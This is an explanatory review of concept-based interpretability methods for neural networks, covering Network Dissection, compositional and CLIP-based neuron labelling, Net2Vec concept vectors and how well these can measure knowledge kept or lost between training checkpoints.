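# Concept-based explanations of neural networks, and what they can say about knowledge kept or lost in training

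## Concepts inside networks, and what a change in knowledge would be

Concept-based explanations describe the inside of a neural network in terms that people recognise, such as "dog", "wheel" or "striped". A network computes with large arrays of unnamed numbers, and a concept-based method links some part of these arrays to a pattern in the images or texts that the network processes. Researchers usually apply these methods to a finished network to find out what it responds to. Some also compare the same network before and after further training to see what changed. Researchers still disagree about whether this comparison can measure how much knowledge the network kept, lost or gained.

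### One network, trained twice

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) took a copy of the image classifier AlexNet that had learned to recognise objects and trained it further to recognise scenes. This experiment is a convenient running example.

AlexNet passes an image through eight layers in sequence, each of which computes new numbers from the ones it receives. The first five layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer consists of units, also called filters, and each unit applies one small set of weights at every position of its input. This produces the unit's activation map, a grid with one activation value per position, where values are high if the input fits the weights. The fifth layer, conv5, has 256 units, so it produces 256 maps per image. If f stands for the first five layers and g for the remaining three, the network's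 output for an image x is g(f(x)).

The weights start random. In training, an algorithm feeds in labelled images, compares the network's scores with the right answers, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The object classifier was first trained on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 object classes. This first run is called pre-training. Fine-tuning starts from the resulting weights and continues training on other data, here Places365, which has 1.6 million photographs in 365 scene classes. The last layer has to change to produce 365 scores instead of 1,000. A saved copy of the weights is called a checkpoint. The relevant comparison is between the checkpoint at the end of pre-training and one taken during or after fine-tuning.

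The fine-tuned network reached almost the same accuracy as a network trained on scenes from scratch, and reached it faster, so something useful carried over, but it is harder to say what. One conv5 unit responded to white dogs in the earlier checkpoint and to waterfalls in the later one. We can't tell from this unit alone whether the network lost some of its knowledge about dogs, or whether other units took over detecting dogs or had done most of the detecting all along.

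### What a concept-based explanation claims

All these methods need a probe dataset, a set of images or texts that researchers run through the finished network to record its activations. An explanation is then a claim that a part of the network is strongly active on inputs that contain a certain recurring pattern, called the concept, and weakly active on others. The part can be a single unit or a direction in activation space. At any one position, the 256 activations of conv5 are the coordinates of a point in a 256-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a weighted mixture of units.

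People can choose the concepts before examining a network. Zhou and colleagues assembled a probe dataset called Broden with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and materials to whole scenes, most of them outlined pixel by pixel. The same vocabulary can be used for every network, but a unit that tracks something absent from it scores badly, even if a person would easily recognise the pattern. *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge* (2020) objects to such lists on the grounds that visual concepts have no standard definitions and that any taxonomy of them may be biased.

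Alternatively, an algorithm finds the patterns, and people name them afterwards or leave them unnamed. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes one such method, which restricts each concept to a connected piece of the input (a patch of an image, part of a sentence) and keeps it close to its nearest neighbours in the training data. A person can then judge what the neighbours share. These methods can find patterns that nobody thought to label. They can also find patterns that match no human notion, and *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) rates classifiers built on unsupervised concepts as less trustworthy for that reason.

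A human vocabulary of concepts stays the same while the network changes between checkpoints. A vocabulary learned from the earlier checkpoint's activations may fit the later checkpoint poorly, and a new one learned from the later checkpoint may contain different concepts.

### Three senses of knowing

"The network knows what a dog is" can mean that someone could read the concept from its activations. The usual test is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to tell images with dogs from images without them using only the frozen network's activations. The classifier has to be linear because the pixels already contain all the available information about the dog. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give the example of the retina, whose signals carry an object's identity in a form that needs much more processing before a simple classifier could read it. A successful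 linear probe shows that this processing has happened.

The same sentence can mean that the network uses the concept to compute its output. To test that, a researcher has to intervene by changing the activations that carry the concept and checking whether the output changes. The sentence can also mean only that the network's behaviour shows the concept, as when it labels a photograph of a dog "dog".

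How easily a probe can read information from a network's activations is an unreliable guide to whether the network uses it. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a vision transformer to count simple shapes. This kind of network keeps a separate vector of activations for each patch of the image. In the final layers, linear probes read the total count from the patches that held a shape with over 90 percent accuracy. Yet when Huang and Chang copied those activations from an image with two shapes into the run for an image with one, the network's answer stayed the same. Copying the middle-layer activations changed the answer from one to two, even though probes did much worse at reading the count there. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), readable information may go unused because activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing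 that later layers never access. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats a successful probe as a source of hypotheses about what a network uses, which interventions then have to confirm.

What a network does can also differ from what a probe can read in it, often because of training. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) applied seven "unlearning" methods, which try to remove chosen training data from a finished network, to the "airplane" class of a ten-class classifier. With four of the methods, the network's accuracy on airplanes fell to zero or a fraction of a percent, while a linear probe on the frozen layers still recognised 70 to 83 percent of them. The baseline may be the most informative result. On a network retrained from scratch without airplanes, a probe still reached 45 percent accuracy, far above the 10 percent expected from guessing, evidently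 in part because features learned for birds and trucks also help identify airplanes. A concept can therefore be partly readable in a network that was never trained on it, so a probe score is weak evidence of retained knowledge without such a baseline.

Ordinary fine-tuning has similar effects. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) reports an experiment very close to the running case. A network learned ImageNet, then indoor scenes, then birds, then flowers. Its ImageNet accuracy fell heavily when measured with the original last layer, but much less when measured with a newly trained linear probe. The paper also gives a thought experiment in which the features just before the last layer are shuffled. Accuracy collapses because the last layer receives its inputs in the wrong order, even though no information is lost.

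Two studies of language models examine changes over the course of fine-tuning. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon almost stopped producing the deleted rules, but their activations still represented deleted and kept versions of the same symbol as equivalent. This equivalence broke down only after orders of magnitude more training steps. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that recall of old facts can collapse during fine-tuning on new facts and then partly return as the same fine-tuning continues. The data contained none of the old facts, so whatever returned must have survived the collapse.

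In the AlexNet case, the behavioural sense of knowing hardly applies. The scene classifier has no output for "dog", so testing whether it still labels dogs correctly requires reattaching the old last layer or training a new one. It may still use animal features, since a cow is decent evidence for a pasture. The claim that fine-tuning destroyed or preserved the network's knowledge of dogs is therefore not definitely true or false until someone specifies which sense of knowing they mean.

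### The claim, and what an exact measure would need

Jiang, Cheng and Li wrote in *Why pre-training is beneficial for downstream classification tasks?* (October 2024) that earlier work with human-annotated or automatically learned concepts "could not quantify the exact changes of knowledge" during training or fine-tuning. For annotated concepts, they cited Network Dissection; a method by Zhou and colleagues; and Net2Vec, which looks for concepts in weighted combinations of units. For learned concepts, they cited a classifier that compares parts of an image with learned prototypes. They did not cite work on sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of directions with only a few active at a time, for this claim. They made the claim in a survey of related work to motivate their own measure, which defines knowledge through the joint effects of several image patches or words on the output.

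The claim could mean that the cited papers did not produce such a quantity or, more strongly, that no method of this type can. Zhou and colleagues had already counted how many conv5 units kept their labels through fine-tuning, so the claim depends largely on what counts as "exact".

Xu Cheng, one of the three, had given a reason in an earlier paper, *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), which faulted the same kinds of method for lacking a "mathematically guaranteed boundary" for the scope of each concept. For example, if "dog", "fur" and "animal" all match something in conv5, their contents overlap, and adding them up counts some of the knowledge more than once. The paper compares layers of one network, but it names two other difficulties that also apply to comparing checkpoints. The features of one layer have no clear counterparts in another,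 and knowledge does not come in countable pieces.

Spelled out, a measure that delivered exact changes between two checkpoints would have to meet these requirements:

- It identifies the same items in both checkpoints, so that "dog" before and "dog" after refer to one thing.
- It expresses the amount of every item, in both checkpoints, in one common unit.
- Preserved knowledge plus discarded knowledge equals the total in the earlier checkpoint.
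- Preserved knowledge plus new knowledge equals the total in the later checkpoint.
- It reports no change when the network computes the same function in other coordinates.

The two sums follow the definitions that Jiang and colleagues give for their own measure. Comparing totals is not enough, because subtracting the first sum from the second cancels the preserved part and leaves only new minus discarded. If a method finds 100 concepts before fine-tuning and 100 after, the result is equally consistent with a network that kept everything and one that replaced everything. Only matching the concepts item by item can distinguish the two. The sums also depend on the assumption that knowledge comes in items with amounts that add. Someone who rejects this assumption can accept the whole claim about concept-based methods without considering it a great loss.

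The requirement about coordinates comes from the literature on comparing networks. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out that two networks can give similar outputs from dissimilar internal representations. For an extreme example, suppose AlexNet's conv5 output f(x) is replaced with Qf(x), where Q is a rotation of the layer's 256-dimensional activation space, and the later layers g first undo the rotation. Since g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)), the network's output for every image stays the same, and a linear probe can read exactly what it could before. Yet when Zhou and colleagues rotated conv5 at random in a scene-trained AlexNet, the number of distinct concepts that matched individual units fell by 80 percent. Anyone who took that number as a measure of knowledge would report a huge loss when there had been none. Fine-tuning does not rotate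 layers at random, and Zhou and colleagues read the drop as evidence that training settles on special axes. But even a modest drift of the axes could be mistaken for forgetting.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) recommends that a similarity measure ignore rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, but not every invertible change of coordinates. The next layer can compensate for any invertible change. If X holds a layer's activations, one row per input, and W holds the next layer's weights, then (XA)(A⁻¹W) equals XW for any invertible matrix A. The paper gives two reasons not to ignore every such A. First, a measure that did so could not distinguish between full-rank representations once the layer had at least as many units as there are inputs. Second, some of these matrices stretch some directions and shrink others, which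 affects how the network learns from then on, because gradient descent, the standard training procedure, is sensitive to scale. For measuring changes in knowledge, the choice depends on what the knowledge is for, since stretching the coordinates in this way leaves the network's current outputs unchanged but may alter what the next round of fine-tuning can do with them.

Much practical work doesn't need most of this. An engineer who wants a warning that fine-tuning has damaged a network's response to pedestrians has to track one concept reliably, but doesn't need a total across all concepts. *Lost or Hidden?* (Filus, Corizzo and colleagues, 2026), for example, sorts the concepts of an earlier checkpoint by what became of them, without requiring the amounts to add up.

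## Network Dissection: labelling single units from an annotated dataset

The unit labels in the AlexNet example, such as "waterfall", come from a method that Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Network Dissection* (2017). The paper by Zhou and colleagues that reports the fine-tuning experiment is an extended version of the 2017 paper. The method scores each unit by how well it outlines a concept in images. If the places where a unit is most active overlap well enough with the places that people have marked as dogs, the unit gets the label "dog". The network needs no further training, only one pass over a set of annotated images.

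### From activations to a label

The annotated images come from Broden ("broadly and densely labelled"), which Bau and colleagues built by merging five existing collections. It covers 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 object parts, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. These add up to more than the total of 1,197, presumably because some words occur in more than one category. The team merged synonyms, ignored distinctions of position such as "left" and "top", and left out labels with fewer than ten example images. Only scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the left front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Coverage is very uneven. An average colour has about 59,000 sample images, an average object 491 and an average scene 38.

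The procedure has six steps:

1. Run every Broden image x through the network and record the activation map A_k(x) of every unit k.
2. For each unit, find the threshold T_k that its activations exceed at 0.5 percent of all positions in all images, so that P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the annotations by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between grid points with weighted averages.
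4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches T_k. The marked pixels are the unit's mask, M_k(x).
5. For every concept c, with annotated region L_c(x), compute the intersection over union across the dataset: IoU = Σ|M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ|M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|.
6. If the IoU exceeds 0.04 for at least one concept, count the unit as a detector and give it the label with the highest IoU.

The sums in step 5 run only over images that have at least one label in the concept's category. Otherwise a dog unit's score would fall when it responded to dogs in texture photographs, where nobody had outlined any objects. Bau and colleagues summarise a layer by its number of unique detectors, counting each different label among its units once, so three dog units add one to the total.

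### What a score of 0.04 means

Suppose a unit's mask covers 50 pixels, a concept covers 100, and they share 30. Together they cover 50 + 100 − 30 = 120 pixels, so the IoU is 30/120 = 0.25. This is a very good score for this method. The best bus and airplane units that Zhou and colleagues found in much deeper networks than AlexNet scored only slightly higher. If the mask and the concept share only 6 pixels, the IoU is 6/144, or about 0.042. The unit still counts as a detector, although 44 of the 50 pixels where it is most active lie outside the concept.

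A mask unrelated to the concept would score far below the 0.04 threshold, even though that threshold looks very lax. If the mask covers a share m of all positions and the concept a share p, they overlap by chance on a share mp. Their IoU is then mp/(m + p − mp), which is never greater than m. Since m is 0.005, a score of 0.04 is at least eight times what chance would give.

The mask's small, fixed size also limits how high the score can be. The overlap can't be larger than the mask, which covers 0.005 of all positions, and the union can't be smaller than the concept, which covers a fraction p. The IoU is therefore at most 0.005/p, which falls below the 0.04 cutoff for a detector once p exceeds 0.005/0.04 = 0.125. So no unit can become a detector for a concept that covers more than about 12.5 percent of the positions, however closely it tracks that concept. The figure is approximate because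 the method sets the activation threshold on all images but computes the IoU only on those with labels of the right category, where the mask may cover somewhat more or less than 0.5 percent.

| Share of positions the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Share of the mask that must lie on the concept to reach 0.04 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.50 | 12% |
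| 5% | 0.10 | 42% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% |

The same score therefore means different things for different concepts. A "detector" of something that covers 1 percent of the dataset may have most of its peak activity elsewhere, while a detector of something that covers 10 percent has to be very precise. Probably no unit can qualify as a detector of a common colour. Each pixel has one of eleven colour names, so a colour covers 9 percent of pixels on average, and a few colours likely exceed the limit. If grey covered a fifth of all pixels, a unit active on every grey pixel and nowhere else would score at most 0.025 for "grey".

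When Bau and colleagues tried cut-offs other than 0.04, the number of detectors changed but the order of the networks they compared did not. This supports statements like "this network has more detectors than that one", but the number has no absolute significance because it depends on the cut-off.

### What the labels showed

To check the labels for units in an AlexNet trained to classify 205 kinds of scenes, Bau and colleagues hired raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each unit, the raters looked at 15 images with the most active patches highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people who had described the same units in an earlier study. The comparison between the two sources included only units for which raters accepted the human description.

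| Layer | Units with an accepted human description | Approval of human descriptions | Approval of Network Dissection labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The 71 percent at conv5 is a share of 194 units, so raters approved the automatic label for about 138 of the layer's 256 units, slightly more than half. They approved scene labels most often there (86 percent) and texture labels least often (39 percent). Bau and colleagues say the result at conv1 was poor because Broden's colours and textures can't describe what most of its units respond to. In conv4, Network Dissection labelled one unit "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines".

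The ratings also show how the concepts change with depth. Of the 57 describable units in conv1, 36 responded to colours and only 2 to objects. In conv5, 12 of 194 responded to colours and 114 to objects. Textures peaked at conv4.

Zhou and colleagues then compared the last convolutional layers of five architectures. ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Deeper networks generally had more, but the count also depends on how many units a layer has, and VGG had the most per unit. Zhou and colleagues also tripled the width of AlexNet's conv5 to 768 units and simplified the network's output stage. They found many more unique detectors at almost the same accuracy. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few.

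The training task also affected which detectors emerged. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained to recognise objects, probably because a scene contains many objects and recognising them helps to identify it. Twelve other networks were self-supervised, meaning they were trained without human labels on tasks whose answers come from the data, such as reassembling a shuffled image, adding colour to a grey one, or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors and few object detectors. The one that coloured grey images had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input contained no colour. All twelve methods date from 2017 or earlier, so the comparison is weak evidence about self-supervised networks in general. A ResNet-18 trained to write image captions also developed many object detectors,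 so human supervision can produce them without class labels.

Changing the training procedure could alter the labels while accuracy stayed nearly the same. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations during training, raised the accuracy of a scene-trained AlexNet from 50.0 to 50.5 percent but markedly reduced the number of unique detectors. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate the axes of its layers as it learns.

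### Single units against random directions

The rotation experiment tested whether it makes sense to label single units. Earlier research had reported that random mixtures of units were just as interpretable. If that were true, rotating a layer's activation space would change which concepts the units detected but leave the number of concepts about the same. Instead, as the first section described, a random rotation of conv5 removed 80 percent of the unique detectors. Zhou and colleagues also tried partial rotations, and larger rotations removed more detectors. They repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and the other on objects. Both lost many detectors, and the scene network, which started with more, lost more.

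A rotation removes no information, but it could still make a layer harder to learn from. To test this, Zhou and colleagues took a scene classifier with 50.3 percent accuracy, froze its convolutional layers, and retrained the three layers after them from random weights, once on the original activations and once on a randomly rotated version. Accuracy reached 51.9 percent without the rotation and 51.7 percent with it.

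The drop in detectors shows that units match Broden's concepts better than random directions do, but a mixture of units chosen to fit a concept could still match it better than any single unit. The experiment also gives a reason to distrust the common practice of judging a unit by its top images. After the rotation, some directions looked like clean head detectors in their most active patches, yet their IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit.

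### Beyond one word from a fixed list

Network Dissection labels each unit with a single word from a fixed list, and it requires people to outline every concept on that list in images. Later methods relax these restrictions.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, allowed labels that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. The mask of "water OR river" consists of all pixels with either label, so the IoU is computed as before. There are too many formulas to try them all, so the algorithm uses beam search. It repeatedly extends each of the ten best formulas by one concept in every possible way and keeps the ten best results. They applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained ResNet-18. The mean IoU of the best label rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Some increase is expected, because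 the shorter formulas remain available and so the best score cannot fall.

The individual labels are more informative than the average. Network Dissection had labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula, which includes pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields, has an IoU of 0.17. The unit apparently responds to sports grounds in general. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged that 69 percent had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 31 percent were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to at least some unrelated things. A unit with a strange formula may still respond to a single concept that Broden does not annotate. The unit labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", for example, responded to vertical rails.

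The procedure also works on text, with words in place of image regions. Mu and Andreas examined a network that decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or neither. Several of its units responded to crude word cues. One made "contradiction" more likely when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second. In the image network, accuracy was higher on inputs that activated units with well-fitting labels (a correlation of 0.31 between IoU and accuracy). In the language network the correlation was negative (−0.60), because the units that short formulas described best were the ones that relied on such cues. A unit with a well-fitting label can therefore still make the network's answers worse.

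Beam search sometimes misses the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) introduces a search that is certain to find it. The algorithm computes an upper bound on the IoU that each unfinished formula could still reach, and discards the formula if another is guaranteed to score above that bound. Beam search returned a different formula for 9 percent of the units examined in a ResNet-18, 23 percent in AlexNet and 39 percent in a DenseNet-161. The differences in score were small. Where the two methods disagreed on the ResNet, for example, the average IoU was 0.073 for beam search and 0.077 for the optimum.

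It seems more serious that formulas with different meanings can have the same score. Beam search labelled one unit "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", and the optimal search labelled it "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". They differ only for ball pits in dining rooms, and the probe dataset has none, so we can't tell from any score on this dataset how the unit would respond to one.

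Formulas still depend on outlined regions and, as *CoSy* (2024) notes, mainly apply to convolutional units. To avoid human annotation, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, used a segmentation model that can outline any list of concepts. They also adopted an earlier proposal to split a unit's activations into five ranges, from weak to strong, and label each separately, so the labels also cover activations that Network Dissection ignores. For a scene-trained ResNet-18, the average IoU in the strongest range was 0.079 with the machine-made outlines and 0.070 with human ones. In the weakest range, it was 0.212 and 0.219 respectively. The weak ranges probably score higher in part because their masks are larger, which raises the IoU ceiling for common concepts.

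CLIP-Dissect, by Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng, needs no outlines because it uses CLIP, a pair of networks for images and texts that gives an image and a matching caption similar vectors. The method records a unit's activation on each probe image, uses CLIP to score how well each candidate word fits each image, and picks the word whose scores best match the activations. *Concept-Monitor* (Khan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) describes this as the same scheme as Network Dissection with a different similarity measure in place of the IoU. One such measure, soft-WPMI, raises a word's score for fitting the images that activate the unit and lowers it for fitting images in general. The candidate words can come from any list, such as one of 20,000 English words. Because each word gets only one score per image, the method has no direct way to distinguish a unit that responds to a dog from one that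 responds to the lawn under it.

MILAN needs no word list. According to *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025), it generates a description in ordinary language from the images that most activate a unit. Its successor, Describe-and-Dissect, describes these images with a vision-language model and then merges the descriptions with a language model.

Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*, kept a list of possible labels but extended it to about two million classes from Wikipedia. They used a logical reasoning program to search for classes that fitted the images that activated a unit but not the images that didn't. For one unit in a classifier of rooms and streets, the program returned "table", "floor", "ceiling", "chair", "lamp", "painting" and several similar words. A person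 would probably have written "furnished room". Dalal and colleagues then downloaded new images for each word to see whether they also activated the unit. The original Network Dissection procedure has no such check, since it chooses a label and scores it on the same data.

### How well the labels describe the units

With so many methods, researchers needed a way to judge the labels. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compared 18 measures by making correct labels worse. One test removed half of a concept's positive examples, which makes the label too narrow. The other added an equal number of random false ones, which makes it too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. IoU's score fell about 94 percent of the time in the first test and 99.8 percent in the second, and it was one of five measures to pass.

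The usual way of asking people to rate labels failed the second test, where its score never dropped. Raters see only the images that activate a unit most, so their approval can't reveal that a label is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a unit that is active on pictures of two dogs and a cat, and inactive on a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The right label is "pet", but "animal" also describes all three pictures that activate the unit, so raters who see only those would have no reason to reject it. The IoU does distinguish between the labels, at 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal". Bau and colleagues showed their raters only highly active patches, so the 71 percent approval at conv5 may include labels that are too broad.

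The IoU passed both tests, but the correlation between a unit's activations and the presence of the concept did better in a further comparison. Oikarinen and colleagues also used units with a known function, such as the output unit for a class, and checked how well each measure separated correct labels from incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the correlation scored 0.88, the IoU 0.81 and the top-images measure 0.67. The IoU probably scored lower than the correlation because it reduces activations to a yes-or-no mask and so ignores how strong they are.

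The IoU may also be too coarse for very specific concepts. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) describes features from sparse autoencoders on photographs of North American birds. It uses four combinations of evidence, drawn from the images that activate a feature most, those that activate it least, and reconstructions made after changing the feature. Across the four combinations, the IoU ranged only from 0.232 to 0.248, and a score based on CLIP from 0.202 to 0.204. The paper concludes that these measures are insensitive to fine distinctions. That is plausible for bird species, but the scores support it only if the extra evidence improved the descriptions.

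*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used correlation to compare the labelling methods on two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, estimated where each concept was present. One of the methods was Linear Explanations, which can describe a unit as a weighted sum such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, but the comparison used a version that allows only one concept.

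| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.034 |
| Compositional formulas | 0.140 | 0.047 |
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.019 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.105 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.185 |
| Linear Explanations, one concept | 0.241 | 0.297 |

There are reasons to be cautious about the ranking. Broden has few of the animal species that an ImageNet classifier needs, and Oikarinen and colleagues expect Network Dissection to do better on scene networks or lower layers. Network Dissection, the formulas and MILAN are designed for two-dimensional activation maps, which the transformer units in this test did not have, so the researchers had to fill a map with copies of a single value. Oikarinen and Weng also invented both CLIP-Dissect and Linear Explanations, and the winning version of Linear Explanations chose its labels with the same SigLIP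 model that scored them. However, Linear Explanations still came first when people did the scoring. In a test of five of the methods, online workers marked which of 90 images per unit contained the concept, and Linear Explanations averaged 0.195, compared with 0.160 for CLIP-Dissect.

Even the winning scores are low. A correlation of 0.2 means the label accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in a unit's activation. Rater errors lower the figure somewhat, but a one-concept label still leaves out most of what these units do. Linear Explanations may lead because it tries to fit the whole range of activations, while most of its competitors describe only the highest ones.

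Labels can also depend on which images are in the probe dataset. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) measured this by drawing 100 new datasets at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and relabelling every unit on each. With Network Dissection, a unit's most frequent label appeared in an average of 79 percent of runs for a ResNet-50 and 91 percent for a vision transformer, but only 28 percent for a ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. CLIP-Dissect varied less between the networks, at 67, 51 and 54 percent respectively, and tended to produce more abstract labels, including "fostering" and "bibliographic". Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection was more stable on the ResNet because it takes location into account.

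Their theory explains part of the instability. The IoU counts only inputs on which the unit or the concept is active, so a rare concept has a small effective sample even in a large dataset. With n such inputs, the error of the measured IoU stays below √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. This is a worst-case bound. As a rough estimate of the typical error, 500 independent inputs and a true IoU of 0.05 give a standard error of about 0.01, as large as the distance to the cut-off of 0.04. Many units have scores in this region, and the average in Mu and Andreas's network was 0.059. So when such a unit has different labels at two checkpoints, a very small change in the weights may have reversed a near-tie between two concepts.

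## Net2Vec and concept activation vectors: concepts as combinations of units

With Network Dissection, a researcher looks for each concept in one unit at a time. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, question whether this is enough, because a layer usually has far fewer units than the number of concepts a network may need to interpret a complex scene. AlexNet's conv5 has 256 units, while Broden alone lists 1,197 concepts. A layer that represents more concepts than it has units must represent at least some of them by combinations of units. This doesn't establish how many, since a network may have learned only a fraction of Broden's list, so Fong and Vedaldi measured how much combinations help. For each concept, they fitted one weight per unit and compared the weighted sum with the best single unit. These weights form the concept vector.

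### Two ways to fit a concept vector

Fong and Vedaldi worked mainly with an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, and fitted concept vectors for two tasks. In the segmentation task, the weighted sum has to outline the concept, so they used the 682 concepts that have outlines in Broden's images. In the classification task, it only has to indicate whether the concept is anywhere in the image, which let them use 1,189 concepts.

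For segmentation, they first turned each unit's activation map A_k(x) into a yes-or-no mask, with the same threshold T_k as in Network Dissection. The predicted outline is

M(x) = σ(Σ_k w_k · 1[A_k(x) > T_k]),

where 1[…] equals 1 wherever the unit exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A pixel belongs to the outline if M is greater than ½, which is the case when the weights of all units active there add up to more than zero. Suppose the vector for "dog" has a weight of 1.2 for a fur unit, 0.8 for a muzzle unit and −1.5 for a grass unit. A pixel where only the fur unit is active is inside the outline, but one where fur and grass are both active is outside, because the sum is −0.3.

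Most concepts cover a small part of an image, so an empty outline would already be right about nearly every pixel. The training loss corrects for this. With L = 1 on pixels of the concept and L = 0 elsewhere, the weights should maximise the average of

α · M · L + (1 − α) · (1 − M) · (1 − L),

where α is 1 minus the average share of the image that the concept covers. For a concept that covers 2 percent, α is 0.98, so each concept pixel counts 49 times as much as a background pixel, and the two groups have equal weight overall. Fong and Vedaldi call this a cross-entropy loss, but it lacks the logarithms of the standard one. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, point out that it is therefore not convex, which means that training can get stuck on weights that are not the best available.

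For classification, Fong and Vedaldi averaged each unit's activation map over all positions to get one number ā_k(x) per unit, and fitted

P(concept in x) = σ(b + Σ_k w_k · ā_k(x)).

They drew images with and without the concept equally often, so guessing gives 50 percent accuracy.

The segmentation task used only images that contain the concept, both for training and for scoring. The "dog" vector therefore has to separate dogs from the sofas and lawns around them, but rarely from cats, which are mostly in other photographs. For the same reason, the IoU scores cannot be compared with those of Network Dissection, which also counts false positives in images without the concept.

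To find out how many units a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi kept the F units with the largest weights, positive or negative, and fitted new weights for these alone. They varied F from 1 to 128 for classification and up to 224 for segmentation.

### Combinations against single units

On average, combinations scored higher than the best single unit in every layer and for both tasks, and up to four times as high for some colours. The table gives the percentage of concepts for which the fitted combination matched or beat the best unit on images not used for fitting.

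| Layer | Outlining the concept | Telling whether it is present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

A single unit is a special case of a combination, with one weight of 1 and the rest 0, so the best possible combination outlines a concept in the training images at least as well as the best unit does. Where the fitted combination did worse, as it did for a quarter of concepts in conv5, the fitting must have gone wrong or failed to generalise. These results therefore don't show that those concepts have a unit of their own. Fong and Vedaldi traced most of the segmentation failures to concepts with only 10 to 100 training images, or to objects that cover less than 1 percent of an image on average, which is less than two positions on conv5's 13 by 13 grid. Rarity was also the main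 problem in classification, where 103 of the 133 failures at conv5 involved concepts with at most 20 positive training images.

The number of units needed depends on the task and the kind of concept. When conv5 units were used to outline concepts, performance peaked at 8 units for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For materials and parts, performance then fell as more units were added, which again suggests a problem with the fitting. In classification, scenes came close to their best result with about 15 units, and most other categories levelled off by 50. So if one conv5 unit switches from responding to dogs to responding to waterfalls during fine-tuning, as in the running example, many other units that help to identify dogs may be unaffected.

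Single units are still informative, since the best units for a concept tend to be important parts of its vector. In conv5, a unit's own IoU for a concept correlated significantly with its weight in the combination (with negative weights set to zero) for 82 percent of concepts. But for many individual images of dogs or trains, the best unit missed the concept entirely, with an IoU of zero, often because its activation never exceeded the threshold.

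Fong and Vedaldi also counted how often each unit was the best one for a concept. Some sharing was inevitable, since 682 concepts divided among 256 units averages 2.7 per unit, but the distribution was very uneven. Some units were best for dozens of concepts, and many were best for none. Concepts that share a unit sometimes have something obvious in common. For example, one conv5 unit responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, a sensible pattern for which Broden has no label.

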